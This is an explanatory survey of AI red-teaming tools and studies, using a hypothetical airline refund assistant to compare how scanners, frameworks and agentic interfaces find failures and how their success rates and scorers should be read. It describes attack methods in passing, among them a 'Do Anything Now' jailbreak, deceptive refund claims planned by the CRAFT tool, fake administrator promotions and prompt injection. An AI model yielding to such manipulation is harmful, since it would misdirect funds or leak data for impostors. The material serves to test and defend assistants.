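An interface can make a test much easier to start without making it any easier to design or interpret. Nobody seems to have measured how much expertise each interface needs, so the requirements below are based on how the tools work.

| Interface | To start a test | To design and interpret a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Basic command-line skills, and a settings file for a custom application | Field knowledge to notice missing goals, programming to add them, attack knowledge to choose among the ready-made attacks, measurement judgement to read the scores |
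| Framework | Programming, and enough attack knowledge to choose an attack | All four, with field knowledge for both the goals and the scorer |
| Graphical interface | Field knowledge for attacks by hand, once a programmer has connected the assistant; some attack knowledge for automated tests | Attack knowledge to get past the first refusal, programming and measurement judgement to turn a conversation into a repeatable test |
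| Agentic interface | A clear request, once a programmer has connected the assistant | Field knowledge for the goals, attack knowledge to check the agent's choices, programming to check its script, measurement judgement to check its summary |

How much programming a test needs depends mostly on the target. A model on a public service may need none, but a programmer has to do some work before any interface can test the airline's assistant. Much of that work happens only once, because the scanner and CoPyRIT can both use the assistant after a programmer registers it as a target in PyRIT.

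Field knowledge doesn't carry over in the same way. Dreadnode could reuse its own goals for Llama Scout, but no ready-made dataset covers the airline's fare rules. In Indicator's guide, testers first define the harms, then build personas, collect prompts and explore by hand. The airline's specialist could probably define the harms better than anyone on the security team.

### Does automation help, or do better attackers automate?

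Some of the best data on manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free Dreadnode site where people try to get secrets out of language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which the site provided sample Python code. The site also verified each success, so nobody had to judge the replies.

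The headline success rates are 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Each person working on a challenge counts as one case, and the case is a success if that person ever solved the challenge, even after 499 failed attempts.

| Unit | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 214,271 | 1.97% |
| One person on one challenge | About 6,600 | 48.8% |
| The same, with no automation | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
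| The same, with some automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| One person, on any challenge | 1,674 | 58.9% |

Of the 347 automated cases, 187 also involved manual work. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 fully automated ones. The paper describes 5.2% in one place as the share of users who automated and in another as the share of attacks that were automated, but the figure matches the share of person-challenge pairs that involved automation (347 of about 6,600).

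People chose whether to automate, and those who did probably differed from the rest. They could program, and they may also have known more attacks or cared more about winning, but the paper reports no measure of anyone's experience.

The comparison between manual and automated sessions also partly reflects how long people kept trying. The researchers inferred automation first from behaviour, such as the number and timing of messages, and then from the verdicts of two language models. They initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual and sessions with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who sent three messages out of curiosity and left would count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8.0.

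Mulla and colleagues also warn that people had more reason to automate hard challenges. That doesn't explain the overall gap, because weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by the number of people who automated it gives about 48%, almost the same as the original figure. Automation, skill and persistence all remain possible explanations. Comparing the same people's results with and without automation would help separate them, but the researchers don't report this. They work for the company that runs the site and sells automated testing.

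Two of the paper's examples suggest what a program and a person each contribute. In one, an automated session got a chatbot to reveal the contents of a hidden database table on its 614th request, long after most people would have stopped. In the other, someone working by hand got a secret on the 12th message by disguising the request as a riddle.

Crucible's users also needed only some of the expertise that the airline needs, because the site gave them a goal and notified them when they reached it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether automation would help a refunds clerk choose goals or recognise a forbidden refund.

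### Novices and experts with the same tool

We found no controlled comparison of novices and experts using the same red-teaming scanner or framework. Deng and colleagues studied only working professionals. The closest study is *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), in which 92 people with different levels of self-rated knowledge wrote jailbreak prompts but did not share a testing tool.

Conventional hacking offers a small analogy. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a person with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience who attempted five competition challenges with an AI agent framework called CAI and solved four. The unsolved challenge also had the lowest success rate among the human competitors, at 25%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single subject, who was also the researcher. As on Crucible, someone else had set the goals.

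Mulla and colleagues offer another analogy, to Burp Scanner and OWASP ZAP, which search websites for common security flaws. They write that such tools changed the search from manual inspection to automated discovery. They don't support the analogy with data comparing untrained users on default settings with trained users.

The analogy still helps show what training might add. A web scanner can't test pages behind a login without an account, and a user who doesn't know those pages exist may assume a clean report covers the whole site. The airline's specialist could make the same mistake with a scan that never tests refund requests. Training may matter even more for her, because many website flaws are flaws on any site, but whether a refund is a failure depends on the airline's own rules.

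Researchers could settle much of this by planting known faults in copies of the assistant, then giving refunds clerks and professional red teamers the same tool. If an easy interface removes the need for expertise, the two groups should report roughly the same faults. If it only makes tests easier to start, the clerks should start testing just as quickly but miss more faults, or report faults that aren't there.

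### What red teamers in China said

Without such an experiment, interviews give some idea of how tools perform at work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. The interviewees included in-house and outsourced red teamers, engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on risk and crisis management. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience in red teaming.

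Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poor in performance or unsuited to their needs. The count excludes the first two interviews, which served to refine the questions. Relative beginners like these are the people easy tools should help most. However, the quoted complaints don't name any tools, so they may not apply to PyRIT or garak.

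Some participants used AI for part of the work. One needed a large amount of convincing misinformation to test a model, but found few good examples online. He had to find those examples himself, but he then had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways, and his team adopted the method.

A university researcher in the study similarly said that, for any tool, experts from each field must write the first examples and principles, because the tool has nothing to start from in a new field. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the airline, where no tool could test for false schedule-change claims until somebody had described one.

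Ren and colleagues also found limits to what field experts contribute. Psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot weren't familiar with how generative AI works. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot delivered the questions. Similarly, the airline's refunds manager might know every fare rule but not how passengers write to a chatbot, which the customer-service specialist is more likely to know.

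An organisation can also waste the expertise it has. The risk expert tested a government chatbot by trying to make it repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, which left little room for his own ideas about risk. Another participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. No interface or training can make up for the kind of pressure described by an outsourced red teamer, who said his boss had hinted that the team should let the defenders win.

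These interviews are evidence of what the participants experienced and believed, but they don't measure how many failures the tools would have found. Also, 17 people recruited through social networks and referrals may not represent red teamers in China, let alone elsewhere.

### Should tools build skill or replace it?

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation should make testers more skilled, not just make tests faster. It also argues that testers should keep control over important decisions and that methods should remain adaptable to particular communities and settings. For example, a tool could train newcomers on harmful material of gradually increasing severity, or generate variations on an expert's prompts.

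The researchers argue mainly by comparison with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. Platforms automated much of this work to save money and time, but the researchers say this may have led companies to treat moderators worse, by expecting them to work faster without more support. Filters that wrongly flag acceptable posts can also add to moderators' workload. The comparison draws on the researchers' earlier studies of content workers, but the paper has no new data on red-teaming tools.

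*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about tools, arguing that more mature ones would lower the barrier to effective AI red-teaming tests. Cybersecurity has mature software collections, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, that automate or simplify common tasks, while the paper describes AI red-teaming tools as largely research code, often without regular maintenance. That description seems too harsh for PyRIT, which Microsoft's red team uses in its own operations. The prediction about the barrier again relies on an analogy, since the paper doesn't measure how testers perform with better or worse tools.

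The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sinha and colleagues want tools to deal with the easy vulnerabilities first, but they still tell red teams to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists about risks in those fields. They therefore expect tools to reduce mostly the need for programming skills and routine attack knowledge. Zhang and colleagues worry about what happens to testers' own skills when automation takes over.

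If the airline's specialist only reads the agent's summaries, she may run hundreds of tests without learning why any attack worked. If the interface shows her the conversations and lets her change the next attack, she will probably learn more, though each test will take longer. Researchers could check this by asking users of both designs to attack a new assistant by hand after six months.

### Where the expertise goes

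A scanner's users need less expertise because toolmakers supply much of it when they choose the scanner's goals, write its prompts and decide what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They found that practitioners' disciplines affected whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification, and that their ideas of risk tended to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. A tester who loads a ready-made dataset accepts its designers' choices, often without knowing what they were.

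Agentic interfaces leave more to the person who writes the request. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the wording of instructions matters. They took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions that named different harms in varying detail. One attacker model then used every version against five target models, refining its prompts by the same method each time. Of the 22,500 planned attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

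Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%), perhaps because definitions made the attacker or the target more likely to refuse. More detail about the harm sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On average, changing the type of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

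The results for examples and definitions are less certain than you might expect from the number of attacks. The rewritten versions kept whatever examples and definitions the original instructions had, so these comparisons rest on only five originals, which also differed in other ways. By contrast, the experiment varied the type of harm and the level of detail directly. Feffer and colleagues saw the same main patterns when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but they did not test human red teamers.

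If the pattern holds for the airline's assistant, the specialist should put her schedule-change story in the attacker's instructions and leave the exact definition of a forbidden refund to the scorer. She can supply the story without any programming or attack knowledge. She would need some understanding of how these attacks behave to know that the definition may work better in the scorer, but a good interface could build that into its request form.

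Reading the results also takes expertise. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a Promptfoo test of an application's access controls, in which 93.33% of cases passed. A manual review then found a failure that the automatic grader had missed, and the pass rate fell to 86.66%. The percentages fit a test of 15 cases, so the review raised the number of failures from one to two. The reviewer had to know what the application should have refused to do, which the web page of results couldn't show.

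Easy interfaces are therefore most likely to remove the need for programming expertise, but only when the target is standard. They can also replace some attack knowledge if someone checks whether the attacks were any good. There is little evidence that they replace field knowledge or measurement judgement.

The airline could divide the work accordingly. A programmer would connect the assistant and write the refund check once, then maintain both. Someone with attack knowledge, perhaps an outside consultant, would review the chosen attacks before the first full run. The specialist would write the goals and update them whenever the fare rules change. Before anyone approved a release, she and a colleague comfortable with statistics would read a sample of the conversations, including some the scorer had marked safe.

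## Which risks does each interface find or miss?

A reviewer can judge only the conversations that a test produced. Suppose an impostor asks the airline's assistant to refund a stranger's refundable ticket. She has the booking reference and asks for the money to go to a different account because the card on file has expired. The refund function accepts a new account whenever the original card has expired, so she gets the money. Every message was polite, the fare rules allowed the refund, and the amount was correct. A general scan could send the assistant thousands of prompts meant to provoke offensive language without triggering this failure.

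### Why more attacks may not mean more coverage

The attack success rate counts how often a target breaks, not in how many ways, as *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) points out. It therefore doesn't show whether thousands of prompts all tested the same weakness. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

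*ASPIRE* (2026) describes a tool for prompt-injection tests and treats each combination of a consequence, an injection method and a hiding place as a separate vulnerability. A search that concentrated on attacks that had already worked found 24 vulnerabilities, with a success rate of 45.5%. One that kept trying new attacks found 81, although its success rate was lower, at 40.0%.

Adaptive attackers are especially likely to repeat themselves if their developers reward them only for success. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's automated red teamer, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites such losses of diversity as a reason to track the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

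One way to compare tools is by *technique coverage*, the share of techniques on a published list that produced at least one successful attack. Damianakis and Psounis use a list of 34 techniques in six classes. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, their tool succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival tool exceeded 65%. However, the comparison favours their tool because that tool works through the same list they use for scoring.

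ASPIRE also measures how evenly the failures are spread, using the Gini-Simpson index:

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of confirmed failures in category $k$. The index is the chance that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. In the airline's earlier example, 12 of 200 attempts succeeded, across six goals. If each of those goals accounts for two successes, $D$ is 0.83. If one goal accounts for seven and the other five for one each, $D$ is 0.63. The success rate is 6% of attempts and 15% of goals in both cases.

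Technique coverage and the Gini-Simpson index both count only successful attacks, so a well-defended target can make a thorough test look narrow. If the assistant resists every attack in German, neither measure shows whether anyone tried German. The airline should record failed attacks as well as successful ones.

### Harms, methods, languages and states

A test can have good coverage in one respect and poor coverage in another. The airline needs to consider at least four kinds:

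| Kind of coverage | What varies | A gap in the airline's test |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | The failure that the test tries to produce | Goals about disclosed bookings, but none about the account that receives a refund |
| Attack methods | How the attacker tries to produce it | Jailbreaks, but no false claims about a schedule change |
| Languages and media | The form of the input | English text, but no Arabic and no photographs of tickets |
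| States of the application | The records, permissions and earlier events when the attack begins | Only bookings with valid cards |

Each kind of coverage multiplies the number of tests. Forty goals, five attack methods, four languages and three booking states make 2,400 combinations. Testing each combination five times would take 12,000 conversations and up to 360,000 model calls, at the earlier maximum of 30 calls per conversation.

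A report can also show full coverage of risk categories and of attack strategies while many combinations of the two remain untested. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a tool that attacks AI agents. Its first 500 successful attacks covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies, which together make 108 possible pairs. Attacks that started from the agent's internal state covered more than 95 of those pairs, but attacks from its environment covered only a little over 65.

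The airline can't test every combination, so it has to decide which ones matter. A test for racist abuse needs to cover more languages than booking states, and the reverse is probably true for refund goals.

Missing a single technique can matter a great deal, because an attacker needs only one that works. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best attack from class $c$. If $C$ contains every class and $S$ contains only the tested ones, then

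$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c.$$

A test that omits the class of attack the target resists least makes the target look safer than it is. In an example that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model survived in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently hadn't explored it thoroughly.

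### Four tools compared in 2024

Brokman and colleagues compared the coverage and scorers of garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing models that write code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They also labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to see how often the tools' scorers were wrong.

The comparison sorts the attacks into five categories. *Gradient-based* attacks use a model's internal calculations to construct an input, and *context and continuation* attacks exploit biases about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or religion. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the four models.

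| Tool | Attack category | Prompts | Reported success rate | Reported scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 45.8–82.4% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
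| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 7.8–56.7% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10–19.5% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 45–50.9% | 10.7–14.3% |

Garak had by far the most prompts, 3,947, but 72% of them were context and continuation attacks. An airline that chose garak for its size would have spent most of the run on these attacks, which don't involve refunds.

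The categories also mix attack methods ("jailbreak" and "multi-turn") with a type of target output ("code generation"). The table therefore can't show how many different harms the 802 jailbreak prompts covered, and it doesn't measure coverage of languages or application states.

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak's attacks were the most effective. Against GPT-4o, its jailbreaks succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 48.6% for CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 7.8% for Giskard. But each tool used its own prompts and scorer, so garak may have had better attacks, easier goals or a scorer that counted more responses as successes.

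### The 37% error

The paper reports that a scorer could have a worst-case error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. This figure restates garak's largest "margin of error", 26%, which comes from context and continuation attacks on Command R. The paper doesn't show how 26% becomes 37%.

The two percentages may differ because they have different denominators. Suppose, with invented counts, that 60 of 100 replies are successful attacks. If the scorer misses 22 of those 60 and wrongly flags four of the other 40, it is wrong about 26% of all replies but misses 37% of the successful attacks. Brokman and colleagues may have calculated the figure differently.

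The 37% may also be a poor guide to most of garak's prompts in that category. Brokman and colleagues list garak's "continuation" attack there, but the replies they labelled came from two other probes, "goodside" and "misleading". In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) later tested a newer version of garak and found that its default scorer for the misleading probe was right only 2% of the time, judged against a model-based verifier. For the continuation probe, the default scorer and a model-based one disagreed on only 1.3% of replies. The misleading probe supplied few of the category's prompts, but if the older version behaved similarly, that probe had a large influence on the error estimate.

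The comparison between scorers is uncertain for two other reasons. Brokman and colleagues excluded ambiguous replies from the labelled set, so the scorers probably make more errors in practice. The errors of 0.1% and 0.2% reported for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks are also hard to explain, because one mistake among the 45 labelled PyRIT conversations would be an error of 2.2%. They could be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, in which case the errors are 10% and 20%.

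Brokman and colleagues call PyRIT's scorers the most reliable. The printed errors have a plain average of about 8% for PyRIT and 9% for Giskard. But if every entry below 1% is really a fraction, the averages become about 12% and 11%, and Giskard has the lower error.

The labelled replies also show how scorers fail. One rule-based scorer treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had said it was willing to write unethical content. A garak scorer missed a successful attack because it looked for a colon after a name and the model had left it out. Brokman and colleagues suggest that a scanner should count as testing for a vulnerability only if its scorer meets a minimum accuracy for it. The rule is sensible for coverage too, since an attack that triggers a failure is of little use if the scorer misses it.

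### Which organisations the tools suit

Brokman and colleagues place the tools on a scale from "ready-to-use" to "do-it-yourself". They recommend ready-made tests with broad coverage for large companies that use language models in many departments, such as sales and human resources. For a smaller, more agile firm with one product, they recommend tests it can adapt.

CyberSecEval is among the most ready-to-use tools and suits organisations whose models write code. Garak's large collection of tests suits red teams with many different applications. Giskard offers some tailoring without much manual work. PyRIT is the most customisable and suits teams that write their own tests, though they need to be good at writing instructions for the attacker and the scorer.

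The airline's assistant team would choose PyRIT under this advice, because the assistant is a single application with its own refund rules. But the scale is based mainly on what an organisation tests rather than who will do the testing. A team without a programmer might get further with Giskard, even if PyRIT could eventually test more.

These were late-2024 versions: garak 0.9.0.14, Giskard 2.14.4 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2.2. PyRIT had no report format then. It has since added ready-made scenarios, printed results and a graphical interface, so it now covers much more of the scale. Garak now limits the length of some probes and can translate prompts, a feature the 2024 comparison lists as missing. These changes have probably altered its mix of prompts, so the 72% may not describe a current scan.

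Garak's scorers seem to have changed less. Erez and colleagues found that 82% of those in version 0.13.2 were still rule-based. Rules that match words in a reply can't detect that a refund went to the wrong recipient when the reply correctly says a refund was issued.

### What general attacks miss in airline customer service

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) reports an IBM experiment that gives more direct evidence about the airline's problem. The researchers attacked customer-service agents that had to follow refund and cancellation rules. They took 50 airline tasks from an existing benchmark and used only the 20 in which the passenger's request would break the rules.

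To find out what a failure would look like, they ran each task with an agent that ignored the rules. They compared its function calls with the permitted ones and inspected the differences by hand. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, whatever it wrote to the passenger.

The CRAFT tool divides the attack among several models. One finds the relevant rules, one plans a deception, one lists facts that the attacker should avoid mentioning, and one talks to the agent. To cancel an ineligible ticket, the attacker might falsely claim to have insurance and avoid mentioning the fare type.

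With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, four attempts at each task gave these results:

| Attack | Successful attempts | Tasks with a success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% | 50% |
| Ordinary requests, without any planned strategy | 42.5% | 60% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65% |
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| CRAFT without the model that finds the rules | 55.0% | 75% |

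The famous jailbreak did worse than simply asking, but only by six attempts out of 80, which could be chance. CRAFT beat the jailbreak by 28 attempts. Removing the rule-finding model lowered CRAFT's success rate from 70% to 55%, which also suggests that knowing the rules helped. However, the test had only 20 tasks, and the models are now old. Nakash and colleagues also gave CRAFT the full policy, which a real passenger may not have.

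Every attack in the experiment, including the jailbreak, started with a suitable goal, such as cancelling a particular ineligible ticket. A default scan would do worse than the results in the table because it wouldn't include that goal.

### What PyRIT lacks for testing agents

Airline agents take actions, and some keep records between conversations or pass work to other agents. The Cloud Security Alliance assessed PyRIT for such systems in June 2026 and found strong support for sending attacks, holding long conversations and logging results. But PyRIT on its own evaluates what an agent writes and can't check what it did.

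The Alliance's ratings combine features that PyRIT lacks ready-made with information that it can't see without outside help. Most of the gaps look less absolute once a programmer can add code and has access to the airline's systems:

| What the test must follow | Alliance's rating | What PyRIT provides | What a programmer could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | Partial | Scores for the agent's written replies | A scorer that reads the refund records |
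| The agent's state | Not supported | A history of the conversation | Code that compares the assistant's stored notes before and after an attack |
| Long tasks | Partial | Conversations with many turns | A check for gradual changes in behaviour across many steps |
| Coordination between agents | Not supported | Attacks on one target at a time | A target that runs the whole group and records the messages between its members |

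The airline has already closed most of the first gap with its refund scorer, but code can't remove some of the other limits. PyRIT can't read the assistant's stored notes if an outside supplier hosts the assistant and doesn't reveal them. The Alliance also notes that network intrusion and bypassing a login fall outside PyRIT's purpose, so the airline needs other security tests for those.

**State.** The airline's test restores the database before each conversation, so it misses failures that depend on what the assistant recorded in an earlier one. Suppose an impostor persuades the assistant to note on a booking that the passenger has proved her identity, and the conversation ends without a refund. A week later, the impostor returns and the assistant relies on that note. To find this failure, a programmer would have to run both conversations without restoring the database in between.

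**Coordination.** The assistant might pass refund requests to a separate payments agent. Each agent could assume that the other checks the account, so neither does. Testing either agent alone might not reveal the problem.

**Long tasks.** A cancelled journey can involve rebooking, a hotel and several compensation claims. The assistant may follow the rules at first but lose track of them after dozens of steps. PyRIT can keep such a conversation going, but the Alliance found no built-in way to measure whether the assistant's behaviour drifts.

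Some of the Alliance's proposed tests involve telling a model that it has been promoted to administrator, then asking for restricted information. The Alliance acknowledges that such roles are simulated. These tests can show whether the airline's assistant accepts the claim. To find out whether that gives the attacker any extra power, a tester must check the real refund function.

The evaluation may also describe an older version of PyRIT. It uses component names that Microsoft has replaced, and it says PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, although the scanner now has ready-made scenarios. The Alliance rates PyRIT's support for checking whole agent systems at 40% but doesn't explain how it calculated this, so the individual gaps are more useful than the percentage.

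### Does the wording of a request change which failures a test finds?

With an agentic interface, the user's plain-language instructions determine much of what gets tested. Before running an experiment on such instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions used in them differed in 13 respects, including length, examples and how precisely they named a risk.

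The 45 versions they tested adapted each original instruction to three types of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. At the lowest level, an instruction might name only physical harm. The middle level would name loss of life, and the highest would add a specific way of causing it.

The effect of detail depended on the harm:

| Type of harm | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
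|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that a precise request can focus the attacker but also trigger a target's defences. This would explain the results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models. Attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with low detail and about 5% with medium or high detail. Success rates also varied with length, from 18.0% for short instructions to 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones. The researchers didn't vary length directly, though, so other differences between the instructions may explain this.

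These results show that instructions changed how often attacks succeeded, but not whether different wording found different failures, because the scorer rated each reply for harmful compliance and didn't classify what had gone wrong. The paper gives a few examples as evidence about content. In one pair, one instruction produced an attack that cast the target as a forum moderator, while another produced an attack about a therapist and a distressed client. The researchers call such examples suggestive.

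To measure how wording affects coverage, testers would need to label each successful attack by failure type and method, then compare the labels across wordings. They could run each wording several times to separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs.

Among the five models with public weights in the earlier comparison, the type of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model, with factors of 1.24 for harm and 1.31 for the model. But when Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model, the variation between models rose so much that the equivalent factor for the model became about 5.7. Changing the type of harm also differs from rewording a request, because it gives the attacker a new goal. If the specialist asks about offensive language instead of refunds, she should expect different failures.

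Feffer and colleagues' practical advice is still sound. They argue that a test can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover, and that testers should publish those instructions with the results. The airline's report should include the specialist's exact request, so readers can see whether she asked about the account that receives the money.

### Finding the misdirected refund

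The airline's current refund scorer would miss this failure because it checks for refunds on bookings where none is allowed, and this refund is allowed. If the testers added the booking to the list of those bookings, the scorer would report a failure even when the assistant correctly paid the ticket holder. The scorer has to compare the receiving account with the original card or another account the airline has verified.

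Each interface needs that comparison and a few other changes:

| Interface | Why the usual test misses the failure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Its goals are general, and its scorer usually reads only the reply | A goal about the receiving account, and a plugin or custom scorer that reads the refund records |
| Framework | Nobody has written the goal or the account check | A few more lines in the custom scorer, and an attacker that knows the expired-card rule |
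| Graphical interface | The assistant's reply looks correct on the screen | A specialist who thinks of the story, and a view of the refund records beside the chat |
| Agentic interface | A request to look for "forbidden refunds" excludes an allowed refund | A request that says who may receive the money, and read-only access to the refund records |

The interfaces make different parts of this easy. A tool that generates attacks from a description, such as Promptfoo or Giskard, might produce the impostor's story if the description mentions refunds to new accounts, but it could still report a pass unless its scorer checks the account. A framework makes the account check easy to add, but an attacker model that lacks the expired-card rule might never try the right excuse.

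The specialist may think of the story soonest because she has dealt with passengers whose cards have expired. In CoPyRIT, she could try it by hand and change the excuse after a refusal. Petri could try many versions of it, but it would have to be connected to the airline's test copy to show whether the real refund function stops the payment.

The test database matters as much as the interface. The refund function accepts a new account only if the original card has expired, so even a convincing lie about a valid card won't work. Suppose the testers try the attack five times on each of three bookings: one with a valid card, one with an expired card and one paid for by an employer. If the assistant fails every time with the expired card and never with the others, the attack's success rate is 33% overall but 100% for the booking with the expired card. If every fictitious passenger in the database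 has a valid card, the rate is zero in all four interfaces.

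## Can results from different interfaces be trusted and compared?

Suppose garak reports a 5% attack success rate for the airline's assistant and PyRIT reports 54%. The assistant may have been equally easy to attack in both tests. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{15} \approx 54\%.$$

A report would show 5% if it counted attempts and 54% if it counted goals. Fifteen attempts per goal isn't unusual, since PyRIT's version of PAIR makes up to 15 by default.

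### Attempts and goals

Published studies have compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper in which a method that varies a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of goals, while another method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. The first method could succeed with any of 392 replies per goal, but GCG got only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

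Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating requests without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model, and collected 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the success rate was 31% with one reply per request, and the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different scorers, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

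The airline shouldn't calculate one rate from the other, because its goals won't all be equally hard. An average of 5% per attempt is compatible with very different results for 40 goals:

| How often attempts succeed | Goals with a success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% of the time for every goal | 54% |
| 20% of the time for ten goals, never for the rest | 24% |
| Every time for two goals, never for the rest | 5% |

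Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their data. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of a single reply, which stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But it gave more requests a small chance of success, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

Attempts on the same goal may also affect each other. An adaptive attacker learns from refusals, which can make later attempts more successful. If nobody restores the booking database, a refund from one attempt can affect the next one. At a temperature of zero, 15 copies of the same message may produce nearly identical replies, so the extra attempts add little information. The airline should therefore count successes both ways from the actual results and state how many attempts each goal received.

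### Correcting for scorer errors

Even when the denominator is clear, the scorer may count some failed attacks as successes and miss some real successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs two properties of the scorer. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of real failures that it flags. *Specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the reported rate $p$ combines correctly flagged failures with false alarms:

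$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$p = (1 - q_0) + (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\theta,$$

and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The same reported rate can be too low or too high, depending on which mistakes the scorer makes:

| Reported rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 95% | About 43% |
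| 30% | 95% | 90% | About 24% |

These error rates are illustrative. The 63% sensitivity matches the worst case Brokman and colleagues reported, a 37% error in detecting successful attacks. The other values are invented.

People must label some of the replies to estimate the two properties, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 30% comes from 600 conversations, and the airline estimates sensitivity from 100 known failures and specificity from 100 acceptable replies. With the values in the table's top row, the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 33% to 54%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the 600 conversations as independent.

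The estimate also depends on which conversations the testers label. Suppose the scorer flags 180 of the 600 conversations, and the testers read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find 90 real failures among the flagged conversations and 20 among the unflagged. Scaled up to all 600, that makes 246 failures, or 41%. But if the testers pool the 200 conversations without scaling, they will calculate a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 89%, and the formula will return 27%. Pooling gives the wrong result because the testers read more than half of the flagged conversations but less than a quarter of the others.

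### When the correction fails

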